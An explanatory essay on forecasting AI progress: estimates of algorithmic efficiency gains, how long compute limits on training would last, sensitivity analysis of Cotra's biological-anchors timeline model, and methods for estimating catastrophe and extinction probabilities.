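Most estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by replacing components of a small modern language model with older ones. Most of the individual improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that preceded today's Transformers. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

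They found a much larger effect when they varied the size of the training run. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more computation. Extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2017, the advantage was about 77-fold. Extrapolated to 1.3×10²² FLOP, the size they use for 2023, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A change in how developers divide computation between larger models and more data gave another 3.7-fold, and all the other improvements together gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these make a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

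An algorithm whose advantage grows with scale can produce apparent progress even after people stop inventing new algorithms. Suppose its advantage grows with the cube root of the computation used, and training runs get 4.1 times larger each year, the trend that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The measured gain then rises by 60% a year, although the algorithm never changes.

The rate therefore depends on which older algorithm serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model handles each piece of text. The efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so its growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the second applies to a developer who already uses Transformers.

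These results rest on a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's review, the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 scale, and the relationship between scale and efficiency could change over that range. Gundlach and colleagues also left better training data out of their experiments, and other work suggests that it matters a lot. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This estimate applies to small models built from public methods and tested on fairly easy questions, and it leaves out whatever the leading companies have learned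 in private.

Comparing algorithms every few months reduces the problem of scale, because training runs don't grow enough in that time for a change of scale to produce much apparent progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably make comparisons this often. Outsiders rarely have the data to do the same.

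### Biased samples and contaminated tests

The newest models tend to have both the best algorithms and the most computation, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to their performance. Ho and colleagues got very different answers from the same data depending on how they separated the two. A regression on computation and release date together gave a 20-fold yearly fall. When they instead estimated k from all models at once, some of the benefit of better algorithms counted as a benefit of computation, and the estimated yearly fall was 2.7-fold.

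The eight-month halving time has a related weakness, because the model behind it assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. That would be 0.05 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.45, or about 1.1-fold a year, which matches the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The review's author, who worked on the original estimate, calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

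Test scores can also rise without a matching rise in ability if test questions leak into the training data or developers train their models for a particular test. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on tests that AI companies advertise with scores on tests that they don't. Models did 0.12 points better on the advertised tests, a difference small enough to be due to chance. At the study's average value of k, however, 0.12 points corresponds to a twofold difference in computation. A distortion that grew from nothing to that size in one year would have doubled the apparent rate for that year, while one that stayed about the same size would not have affected the rate.

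### Using the estimates together

An analyst should begin with the decision and look for the measurement that fits it:

| Question | Closest measurement | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| How soon can others reproduce today's best model? | MIRI, median and weighted mean | 16-fold to 60-fold |
| How much are better algorithms helping the leading developers? | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold |
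| How much more can someone do with a small, fixed amount of computation? | Gundlach and colleagues at 10¹⁶ FLOP; Patel and Han at 10¹⁹ | 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold |

Averaging across the rows would not give the right figure for any of the questions. The geometric mean of 1.9, 6 and 60 is about 9, which is too high for a hobbyist with a few chips and probably too low for a government worried about imitators. Averaging makes more sense within a row, where the estimates concern the same thing. It should be done in orders of magnitude per year, so that a single estimate of 400-fold doesn't dominate the result.

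Even similar estimates may share an error. MIRI and Ho and colleagues both relied on Epoch AI's figures for training computation, so a mistake in those figures would affect both results. If n estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of s, and a shared bias with a standard deviation of t, the standard deviation of their average is

√(s²/n + t²).

Averaging more estimates reduces their independent errors but not a bias they share. Suppose that nine estimates average 10-fold a year, with standard deviations of 0.4 orders of magnitude for the independent errors and 0.3 for the shared bias. Ignoring the bias gives an 80% interval from about 7-fold to 15-fold. Including it gives 4-fold to 26-fold, and even unlimited estimates from the same data would narrow this only to 4-fold to 24-fold. The published 80% intervals are wider still, at 2-fold to 50-fold from Epoch AI and 2-fold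 to 200-fold from MIRI, which seems reasonable when nobody knows the size of the shared bias.

The range should also allow for changes in the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its main finding, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's measure includes the effects of more computation, so it isn't a rate of algorithmic progress. But if algorithmic progress also doubled in pace, a sixfold yearly fall would become 36-fold, and an estimate based on models from 2023 to 2025 would be out of date.

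### How long a limit on training would last

Suppose that the smallest model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴. The limit stops working once the requirement has fallen a hundredfold, which takes 2 / log₁₀ g years. The table also shows a limit of 10²⁵, which leaves a tenfold margin:

| Fall per year | Limit of 10²⁵ FLOP lasts | Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP lasts |
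|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 24 years | 48 years |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |
| 200-fold | 5 months | 10 months |

Across MIRI's 80% interval, the stricter limit lasts from ten months to more than six years. At the slowest rate of progress in that interval, governments would have time to negotiate a replacement. At the fastest, the treaty might fail before most of them had ratified it, unless it lowered the limit automatically every few months.

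The same arithmetic applies to compute thresholds that trigger regulation. Anthropic once supported 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, this tenfold reduction offsets 15 months of algorithmic progress.

A strict limit might also slow the progress that undermines it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if the largest gains appear only in large training runs, developers who can't scale up won't get them, and may not discover which ideas would have worked. However, Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates how much computation went into developing 36 innovations used in two leading models, and concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic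 progress dramatically. The two findings are compatible, since researchers under a limit might keep inventing better algorithms that bring smaller gains at the scale they can use. None of the measurements in the previous table covers this situation, because they all come from a period when training runs could grow freely.

The starting requirement is uncertain too. In a forum discussion of Anthropic's figures (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), backslashN worried that unmonitored computation might soon be enough to train dangerous models. One reply was that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. If the true requirement in the example is 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, the limit of 10²⁴ lasts half as long, whatever the rate of progress, and the limit of 10²⁵ has no margin from the day it takes effect.

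## Finding the parameter that decides the answer: sensitivity analysis

How long a limit on training lasts depends both on how fast algorithms improve and on how much computation a dangerous model needs to begin with. An analyst who has time to study only one of these would usually use sensitivity analysis to decide which matters more. Andrea Saltelli, who has written much of the standard guidance on the subject, distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which estimates how uncertain a result is. Sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs that uncertainty comes from.

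An invented example shows how the main methods work. Suppose that some AI capability needs D more orders of magnitude of effective compute than developers have today, and that D is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. Effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and g has a log-uniform distribution from 3 to 12. The waiting time in years is

T = D / log₁₀ g.

### Changing one input at a time

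The simplest method starts from a best guess for every input and changes one input at a time. With D at 6 and growth at sixfold a year, the wait is 7.7 years. Raising D from 0 to 12 lengthens the wait from zero to 15.4 years. Slowing growth from 12-fold to threefold a year lengthens it from 5.6 to 12.6 years. By this test, D matters about twice as much as growth.

Because the method changes one input at a time, it never combines a high D with slow growth. If D is 12 and growth is threefold, the wait is 25 years. The longest wait the method found was 15.4 years, and there is about a one-in-ten chance that the actual wait is longer. The problem gets worse as the number of inputs rises. In *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni picture the possible combinations of inputs as a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest ball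 that fits inside the cube. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square, but with ten inputs it fills only 0.25% of the cube. The fault is common. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed highly cited papers and found that 42% failed to explore the range of their inputs properly.

### Dividing up the variance

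The mathematician Ilya Sobol developed a method that varies all the inputs together and divides the variance of the output among them. An input X gets the share

S = Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T),

where E[T | X] is the average wait for a given value of X while the other inputs stay uncertain. The share is how much of the variance you could expect to remove by learning X.

In the example, T equals D times W, where W is 1/log₁₀ g. Because D and W are independent, the variance splits into three parts:

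| Source | Formula | Variance (years squared) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| D alone | Var(D) × E[W]² | 22.1 | 81% |
| Growth alone | E[D]² × Var(W) | 3.8 | 14% |
| Interaction | Var(D) × Var(W) | 1.3 | 5% |

The interaction arises because faster growth saves more time when D is larger. Going from threefold to 12-fold growth saves 14 years if D is 12, but only about one year if D is 1. Most models are too complicated for exact formulas, so analysts estimate the shares by simulation. A common scheme for k inputs takes k + 2 batches of runs, so a model with 20 inputs and batches of 10,000 needs 220,000 runs.

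The shares depend on the ranges the analyst puts in. If the analyst were sure that growth lay between threefold and fourfold, growth would account for about 1% of the variance instead of 14%. Fixing growth at a single value would make its share zero, however wrong that value was.

### The value that reverses the decision

Threshold analysis finds the input value at which a decision would change. Suppose a government will begin expensive preparations if the chance that the capability arrives within five years is above one in three. For g-fold growth, that chance is 5 log₁₀ g / 12. It is 20% at threefold growth and 45% at 12-fold, and it reaches one in three at 6.3-fold. The government therefore needs to know only whether growth is above or below 6.3-fold.

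The threshold for one input can depend on another input. If the upper limit on D is 10, the government should prepare once growth exceeds 4.6-fold, but if the limit is 15, it should prepare only once growth exceeds tenfold. To find the probability that growth exceeds the threshold, the analyst also needs a distribution for growth, and the log-uniform one gives 46%.

The government's problem seems to conflict with the variance shares, since growth accounts for only 14% of the variance but can reverse the decision. Changing the output that one measures doesn't remove the conflict:

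| Output | D alone | Growth alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Logarithm of waiting time | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Whether it arrives within five years (yes or no) | 81% | 2% | 17% |

D comes first in every row and is worth learning if possible, but the government can't learn it before it has to choose. It must act on a probability that already averages over every possible value of D, and growth is the only remaining input that can change it. Researchers can also measure growth year by year. An analyst should therefore measure the sensitivity of the quantity the decision uses, which here is the chance of arrival within five years, not the length of the wait.

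### The biological-anchors forecast

*Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), an influential forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, has the same structure as this example. It models when a developer could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. Cotra warned that "many input parameters aren't pinned down well".

Cotra began with the computation that training would take using 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew this figure, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered several accounts of how much computation went into producing a brain. Epoch AI's 2022 summary gives the median for each of these "anchors". The weights come from *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), Scott Alexander's review of the forecast. Epoch AI's summary gives slightly different weights for the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors, 15% and 20%.

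| Anchor | What training is assumed to take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
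| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | More than any of the anchors suggests | – | 10% |

Several of these start from Carlsmith's estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. A childhood lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so the simplest lifetime figure is 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what developers were already using. Cotra raised it by several orders of magnitude, partly because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because the low figure implied that existing systems already had a good chance of being transformative.

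For the three horizon anchors, Cotra assumed that a machine would need ten times the brain's computing power, and used the observed behavior of neural networks to estimate how much data a network of that size would need. The horizon is roughly how much experience the system must go through before it is clear whether a change has made it better or worse. This is clear almost immediately for a program that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company. Each of these anchors has a log-uniform distribution over its range of horizons. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the model.

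The evolution anchor multiplies about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ FLOP/s for each animal. The last figure is for a nematode worm, and it is applied to every animal because nematodes far outnumber the rest. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), the distribution from all the anchors together assigns a non-negligible probability to every order of magnitude from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

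Three trends then determine when anyone could afford this. Cotra assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years. The result was a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

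### Which inputs move the date

A stripped-down version of the model shows how the date responds to each input. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Suppose that the price and the spending follow Cotra's assumptions, that the largest economy starts at $21 trillion and grows 3% a year, and that the computation needed halves every three years. A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, near the middle of her distribution, then becomes affordable in 2049. Changing one input at a time gives:

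| Input | Values tried | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Computation required with 2020 algorithms | 10³² or 10³⁷ FLOP | 2038 or 2057 |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2 or 3.5 years | 2045 or 2054 |
| Halving time of the computation needed | 2 or 3.5 years | 2044 or 2050 |
| Ceiling on spending, as a share of GDP | 3% or 0.1% | 2047 or 2053 |

The requirement has by far the largest effect, at 19 years, and Cotra spent most of her time on it. Algorithmic progress has one of the smallest effects, at about six years. But the table covers only her range for it, for which she had little evidence. In passages that Alexander and others have quoted, she wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which implies that the computation needed halves every 16 months. She lengthened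 the halving time because she expected slower progress on a broad task than on a narrow one with a clear benchmark, and added that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

With the 16 months unchanged, the simplified model gives 2040 instead of 2049. With the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI later estimated, it gives 2033.

In 2022, Alexander tested Cotra's spreadsheet by changing the weights on the anchors, cutting the ceiling on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowering economic growth to 2%, slowing the fall in prices to a halving every 3.5 years, and speeding up algorithmic progress to a halving every 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the forecast look robust. However, faster algorithmic progress had the opposite effect to the other changes to the trends. In the stripped-down version, it would bring the date forward from 2049 to 2041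 by itself, but all four changes to the trends together give 2046. Changing several inputs at once can hide a strong effect if the changes offset one another, which is why variance-based methods run thousands of combinations.

Alexander also noticed that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, although the anchors themselves spanned seventeen orders of magnitude. Much of this agreement comes from the arithmetic of exponential growth, so it is weaker evidence for the date than it may seem. In the stripped-down model, a 100,000-fold difference in the requirement changes the date by only 19 years.

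### How the inputs turned out

The forecast has a median of 2052, with wide uncertainty on both sides, and nobody can score it directly until transformative AI arrives. But the growth rates it assumed can already be checked. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports such a check, using John Crox's 2025 comparison with Epoch AI's data. Physical computation for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow about 30% a year, but her forecasts of spending and prices were fairly close.

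Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson (who built on her model in 2023) expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. That number may be a slip, because he also gives it as the measured growth of physical computation alone. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply out to about 2.4-fold a year. Algorithmic progress explains most of the error in either figure. Measured in orders of magnitude, it accounts for about 77% of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold, and 56% of the gap between 2.4-fold and 10.7-fold.

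Faster growth raises the probability for every coming year. If credence about the requirement were spread evenly over 20 orders of magnitude, each would get 5%. Growth of 2.4-fold a year covers 0.38 orders of magnitude, which adds about two percentage points to the probability each year, while growth of 10.7-fold adds about five.

Davidson's model, from a report for Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. Alexander gives its median as 2043 and reports that Crox's recalculation moved it to 2030, close to what many forecasters now expect. In Crox's calculation, Epoch AI's growth figures alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, and the rest of the shift came from a lower estimate of the computation required. Crox based that estimate on a judgment that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research.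 That judgment is much harder to check than a growth rate, so the agreement with current forecasts is weaker support for the model than it seems.

### Critics who blamed the inputs

Some critics had doubted these inputs years before the look-back. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model depended mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law (the long-running fall in the cost of computation) would continue, because with enough cheap computation even a method as wasteful as rerunning evolution would eventually work. He also mentioned briefly that the forecast for algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Alexander thinks he was wrong about Moore's law but right that one or two hastily chosen inputs drove the result.

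The 2022 commenter on Cotra's draft objected that she had given the requirement a very wide distribution but used point estimates for prices, algorithmic progress and spending, so the final distribution didn't reflect her uncertainty about those three. The commenter concluded that the final distribution should be wider, and also later, because they expected prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did. A reader replied that widening a distribution also makes early dates more likely. Prices then fell about as fast as Cotra had assumed, and the early dates gained the most support.

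Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, replaced the inputs he disagreed with:

| Input | Cotra | Hobbhahn |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time of the computation needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Machine's computing power relative to the brain's | 10 times | 0.3 times |
| Weight on the evolution and genome anchors | 20% | 4% |
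| Median | 2052 | 2036 |

He too thought the model overconfident, because it treated central quantities such as the pace of algorithmic progress as fixed numbers. His personal median was 2041, with a wider spread than his version of the model produced. He was right that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra assumed, but his own figure was still too slow, since a threefold yearly gain halves the compute needed every seven and a half months. He later withdrew his assumption that prices would fall more slowly, the only one of his changes that had pushed the date back. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier.

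The Forecasting Research Institute tested how the results of Cotra's model change when other people choose some of the inputs. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction. Hadshar and the institute then put the superforecasters' median forecasts for prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency into the model, leaving Cotra's compute requirement unchanged. With these inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, compared with about 46% by 2050 in Cotra's version.

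The inputs that Cotra had studied least could therefore move the median by decades. Superforecasters did not solve the problem either. Hadshar found that some of their answers were already inaccurate by 2023, even though they made their forecasts two years after Cotra made hers, and for an earlier date.

### What a formal analysis could have caught

Alexander suggests that if Cotra had put distributions on the growth rates, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified them as crucial. That would depend on which output she measured. A variance-based analysis of the arrival date would probably have ranked the requirement first, as in the invented example, which would have supported her decision to spend most of her time on it.

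An analysis of the chance of early arrival would have given more warning that the rate of algorithmic progress matters. In the stripped-down model, if the computation needed halves every three years, effective compute reaches about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which is above the median of only one anchor, the lifetime anchor, with a weight of 5%. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, effective compute reaches 5×10³² by 2030, which is above the medians of both the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, with a combined weight of 25%. This difference would matter a great deal to a funder deciding whether to support work that is useful only if AI comes within ten years, even though algorithmic progress adds little to the variance of the date.

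Threshold analysis would have been the easiest check. The date would move up from 2049 to 2040 only if the computation needed halved every 17 months or faster, and the halving time reported in Cotra's main source was 16 months. When the only good measurement of an input is this close to a threshold, the input should be researched further before anyone relies on the result.

But no method could have supplied the right range for algorithmic progress. The studies Cotra knew of gave halving times from 13 to 36 months. Running the stripped-down model over that range gives dates from 2038 to 2049. That would have been a useful warning, but it would still have excluded 2033. To include the later measurements, she would have needed a range wider than all the published evidence. She had some reason to choose a wider range, because the evidence came from a few narrow tasks and she was applying it to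 a very different task.

Wider ranges can also make a forecast less informative. If Cotra had also allowed for much slower progress, the model would have given more weight to the next century as well as to the next decade. The 2022 commenter believed before reading the report that AI was roughly 10 to 100 years away, and saw little reason in it to narrow that range. A distribution that honestly reflected the uncertainty in every input might have left many readers' estimates unchanged.

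### When the model itself is in dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is a series of dialogues, including one with Hans Moravec, who in the 1980s used careful graphs of computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky mainly objects that how much computation the brain does has no bearing on how much a machine will need, because the two work differently. Alexander illustrates this with a Victorian scientist who wonders when people will travel through space. The scientist sees that the Moon does so, measures it, and predicts that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. Ships were in fact getting bigger, so he could have carefully extrapolated when they would reach that size.

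Sensitivity analysis would not have helped the scientist. He could have varied the size of the Moon and the growth rate of ships over any range and found that the growth rate mattered most, without learning that size was irrelevant.

Yudkowsky also questioned whether better algorithms act as a multiplier on computation. At Cotra's rate, ten years of algorithmic progress is worth roughly a tenfold increase in computing power. In a passage quoted in Alexander's 2022 review, Yudkowsky applied this to AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading professional at Go in 2016. The rate implies that someone in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times as much computing power, but researchers in 2006 were only beginning to work out how to train networks with many layers. If no realistic amount of extra hardware would have made up for that missing knowledge, "effective compute" poorly describes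 what changed between 2006 and 2016, and a more accurate growth rate for it would not fix the model.

In his 2026 post, Alexander defends the model's structure. He argues that AI has improved since 2020 mainly through more computation and more efficient use of it, much as Cotra assumed, and that the new paradigm he understood Yudkowsky to expect has not appeared. He accepts that Yudkowsky was right about the date. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either current methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones before 2050, and so far the first looks correct. Alexander also points out that the strange anchors at the high and low ends roughly cancel out. The forecast barely changes if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

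A rebuttal published the same month disputed both points. It argued that the nematode calculation should have discredited the process that produced all the anchors, since worms have nothing to do with how much computation it takes to build a mind. Its example was an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and another 10% chance that generous aliens arrive. The two extremes may cancel out, but a prime minister would be right to distrust the rest of the forecast. Showing that a result doesn't depend on one doubtful input does not show that the other inputs are sound.

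Another claim in the rebuttal is that a change of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has already happened. Around 2024, developers found that models do much better on hard problems if they compute for longer before answering. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A model based only on training computation would miss much of the progress that came from longer computation before answering. Alexander mentions the same development but considers it too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about how large a change must be to count against the model.

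A sensitivity analysis can't test inputs that the model leaves out. Cotra's model had no term for the length of training runs, which grew, or for AI systems speeding up research. Alexander reports that when Davidson added such speed-ups, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. This ten-year shift is larger than the stripped-down model gives for most of the inputs Cotra included.

One way to gauge this kind of error is to compare a model's output with forecasts people make without having to use the model. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave a 60% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2100. The tournament also asked the superforecasters directly for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2100, which is roughly what transformative AI would mean. Their median answer was 2.75%. The two questions differ, because a developer might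 be able to afford transformative AI and still not build it. Even so, a twentyfold gap suggests that the superforecasters rejected the model's assumptions and not just her inputs. They may have been wrong to do so, since computation and algorithms have advanced faster than either they or Cotra forecast.

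## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

The superforecasters were not required to use a model for their 2.75% estimate, and most estimates of the risk of human extinction come from similar judgments. Scientists can make better estimates for a few kinds of catastrophe, because smaller versions happen often enough to be counted.

### Extrapolating from small disasters

Asteroid impacts are the best case for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain how the estimate works in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Observers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and impacts become less frequent in a regular way as their energy rises. Scientists extend this pattern to estimate how often impacts larger than any they have seen occur. They also use data from nuclear weapons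 tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

Suppose that impacts releasing at least a kiloton of energy happen three times a year, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer. An impact ten billion times as energetic then has a yearly probability of 3/8¹⁰, or about one in 360 million. If the factor is seven instead of eight, the probability is about one in 94 million, and if it is nine, about one in 1.2 billion. The extrapolation covers ten orders of magnitude, but these answers differ only about twelvefold. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about one in a billion a year for large impacts.

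The same method works badly for terrorism, partly because weapons and the people who use them change from decade to decade, unlike the physics of asteroids. titotal takes a dataset of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, in which larger attacks are also rarer in a regular way, and extends the pattern to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction in the next 50 years, an estimate titotal advises readers not to take seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds seven more. The pattern's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

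### Multiplying failure rates

Nuclear engineers have seen few meltdowns but many broken pumps and valves. They estimate the chance of a meltdown by multiplying the failure rates of the parts that would all have to fail. Each rate comes with an error factor, the ratio between its 95th percentile and its median. If the rates are independent and log-normal, the error factor E of the product follows from

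(ln E)² = (ln E₁)² + (ln E₂)² + …

Suppose that a reactor loses cooling only if a pump fails (one in 1,000, with an error factor of 3), its backup fails (with the same probability and error factor), and the operators don't restore cooling in time (one in 10, with an error factor of 10). The median is one in 10 million and the combined error factor is 16, so the 90% range runs from one in 160 million to one in 620,000. But if one pump failure in ten comes from a flood that also disables the backup, the probability is about one in 100,000, which is far above that range. The error factors cover mistakes in the rates, but not in the assumption that the failures are independent.

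The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first large study of this kind. It estimated one core melt for every 20,000 years of reactor operation. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and a core partly melted at Three Mile Island the next year. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years, and three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had melted five cores. At the study's rate, the expected number of accidents was 0.7, and the chance of three or more was about 4%.

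The comparison is a little unfair, since the study examined two American plants and the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design. If we take the comparison at face value, the estimate was too low by a factor of four to seven, which is a small error compared with those of other estimates in this field. Such calculations are weakest when one event can cause several failures, as at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors.

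### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord and colleagues argue that a very low calculated risk mostly reflects the chance of a mistake. If a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

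In their example, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The second term, the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

A one in 1,000 chance that a scientific argument is flawed is a generous assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong in 1–2% of cases. An argument can also fail in several places. If its background theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, its model a 99% chance and its arithmetic a 99.9% chance, the chance of at least one flaw is 1.2%.

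The argument matters most for extremely small numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. Nobody can be that sure of a physical theory, or even of having copied an equation correctly. But if the stated risk is 10%, a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw in the reasoning makes almost no difference.

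One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. By the same reasoning, a stated risk close to 100% should come down. Another objection is that every new safety argument could be flawed too, so the doubt never goes away. But it shrinks if the arguments are independent. With two independent arguments, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk in the example falls to about two in a billion.

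The weakest input is the risk if the argument is flawed. The table keeps the report's figure at one in a billion:

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion |

If an argument that something is safe turns out to be flawed, the risk is roughly what a person would have estimated without the argument, and people's estimates can differ by many orders of magnitude. For example, a mistake in a proof that kettles can't destroy the world would not make kettles dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can supply this estimate, or the probability that the model itself is wrong, so someone has to guess both.

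### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was the most elaborate attempt so far to collect such guesses. As *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes, it ran from June to October 2022. The experts and superforecasters went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and could earn money by persuading others. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were:

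| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

The medians differ eightfold, but individual estimates differ much more. In the combined estimates of experts and superforecasters, the 5th percentile is about one in a million and the 95th is 37%, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*.

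The argument from faulty calculations casts doubt on the lowest of these answers. Someone who gives one in a million, and admits a 1% chance that their reasoning is wrong, must also believe that the risk would be below one in 10,000 if that reasoning were wrong. That could be true, but it is a strong claim about a technology nobody has built yet. The argument hardly affects an estimate of 3%.

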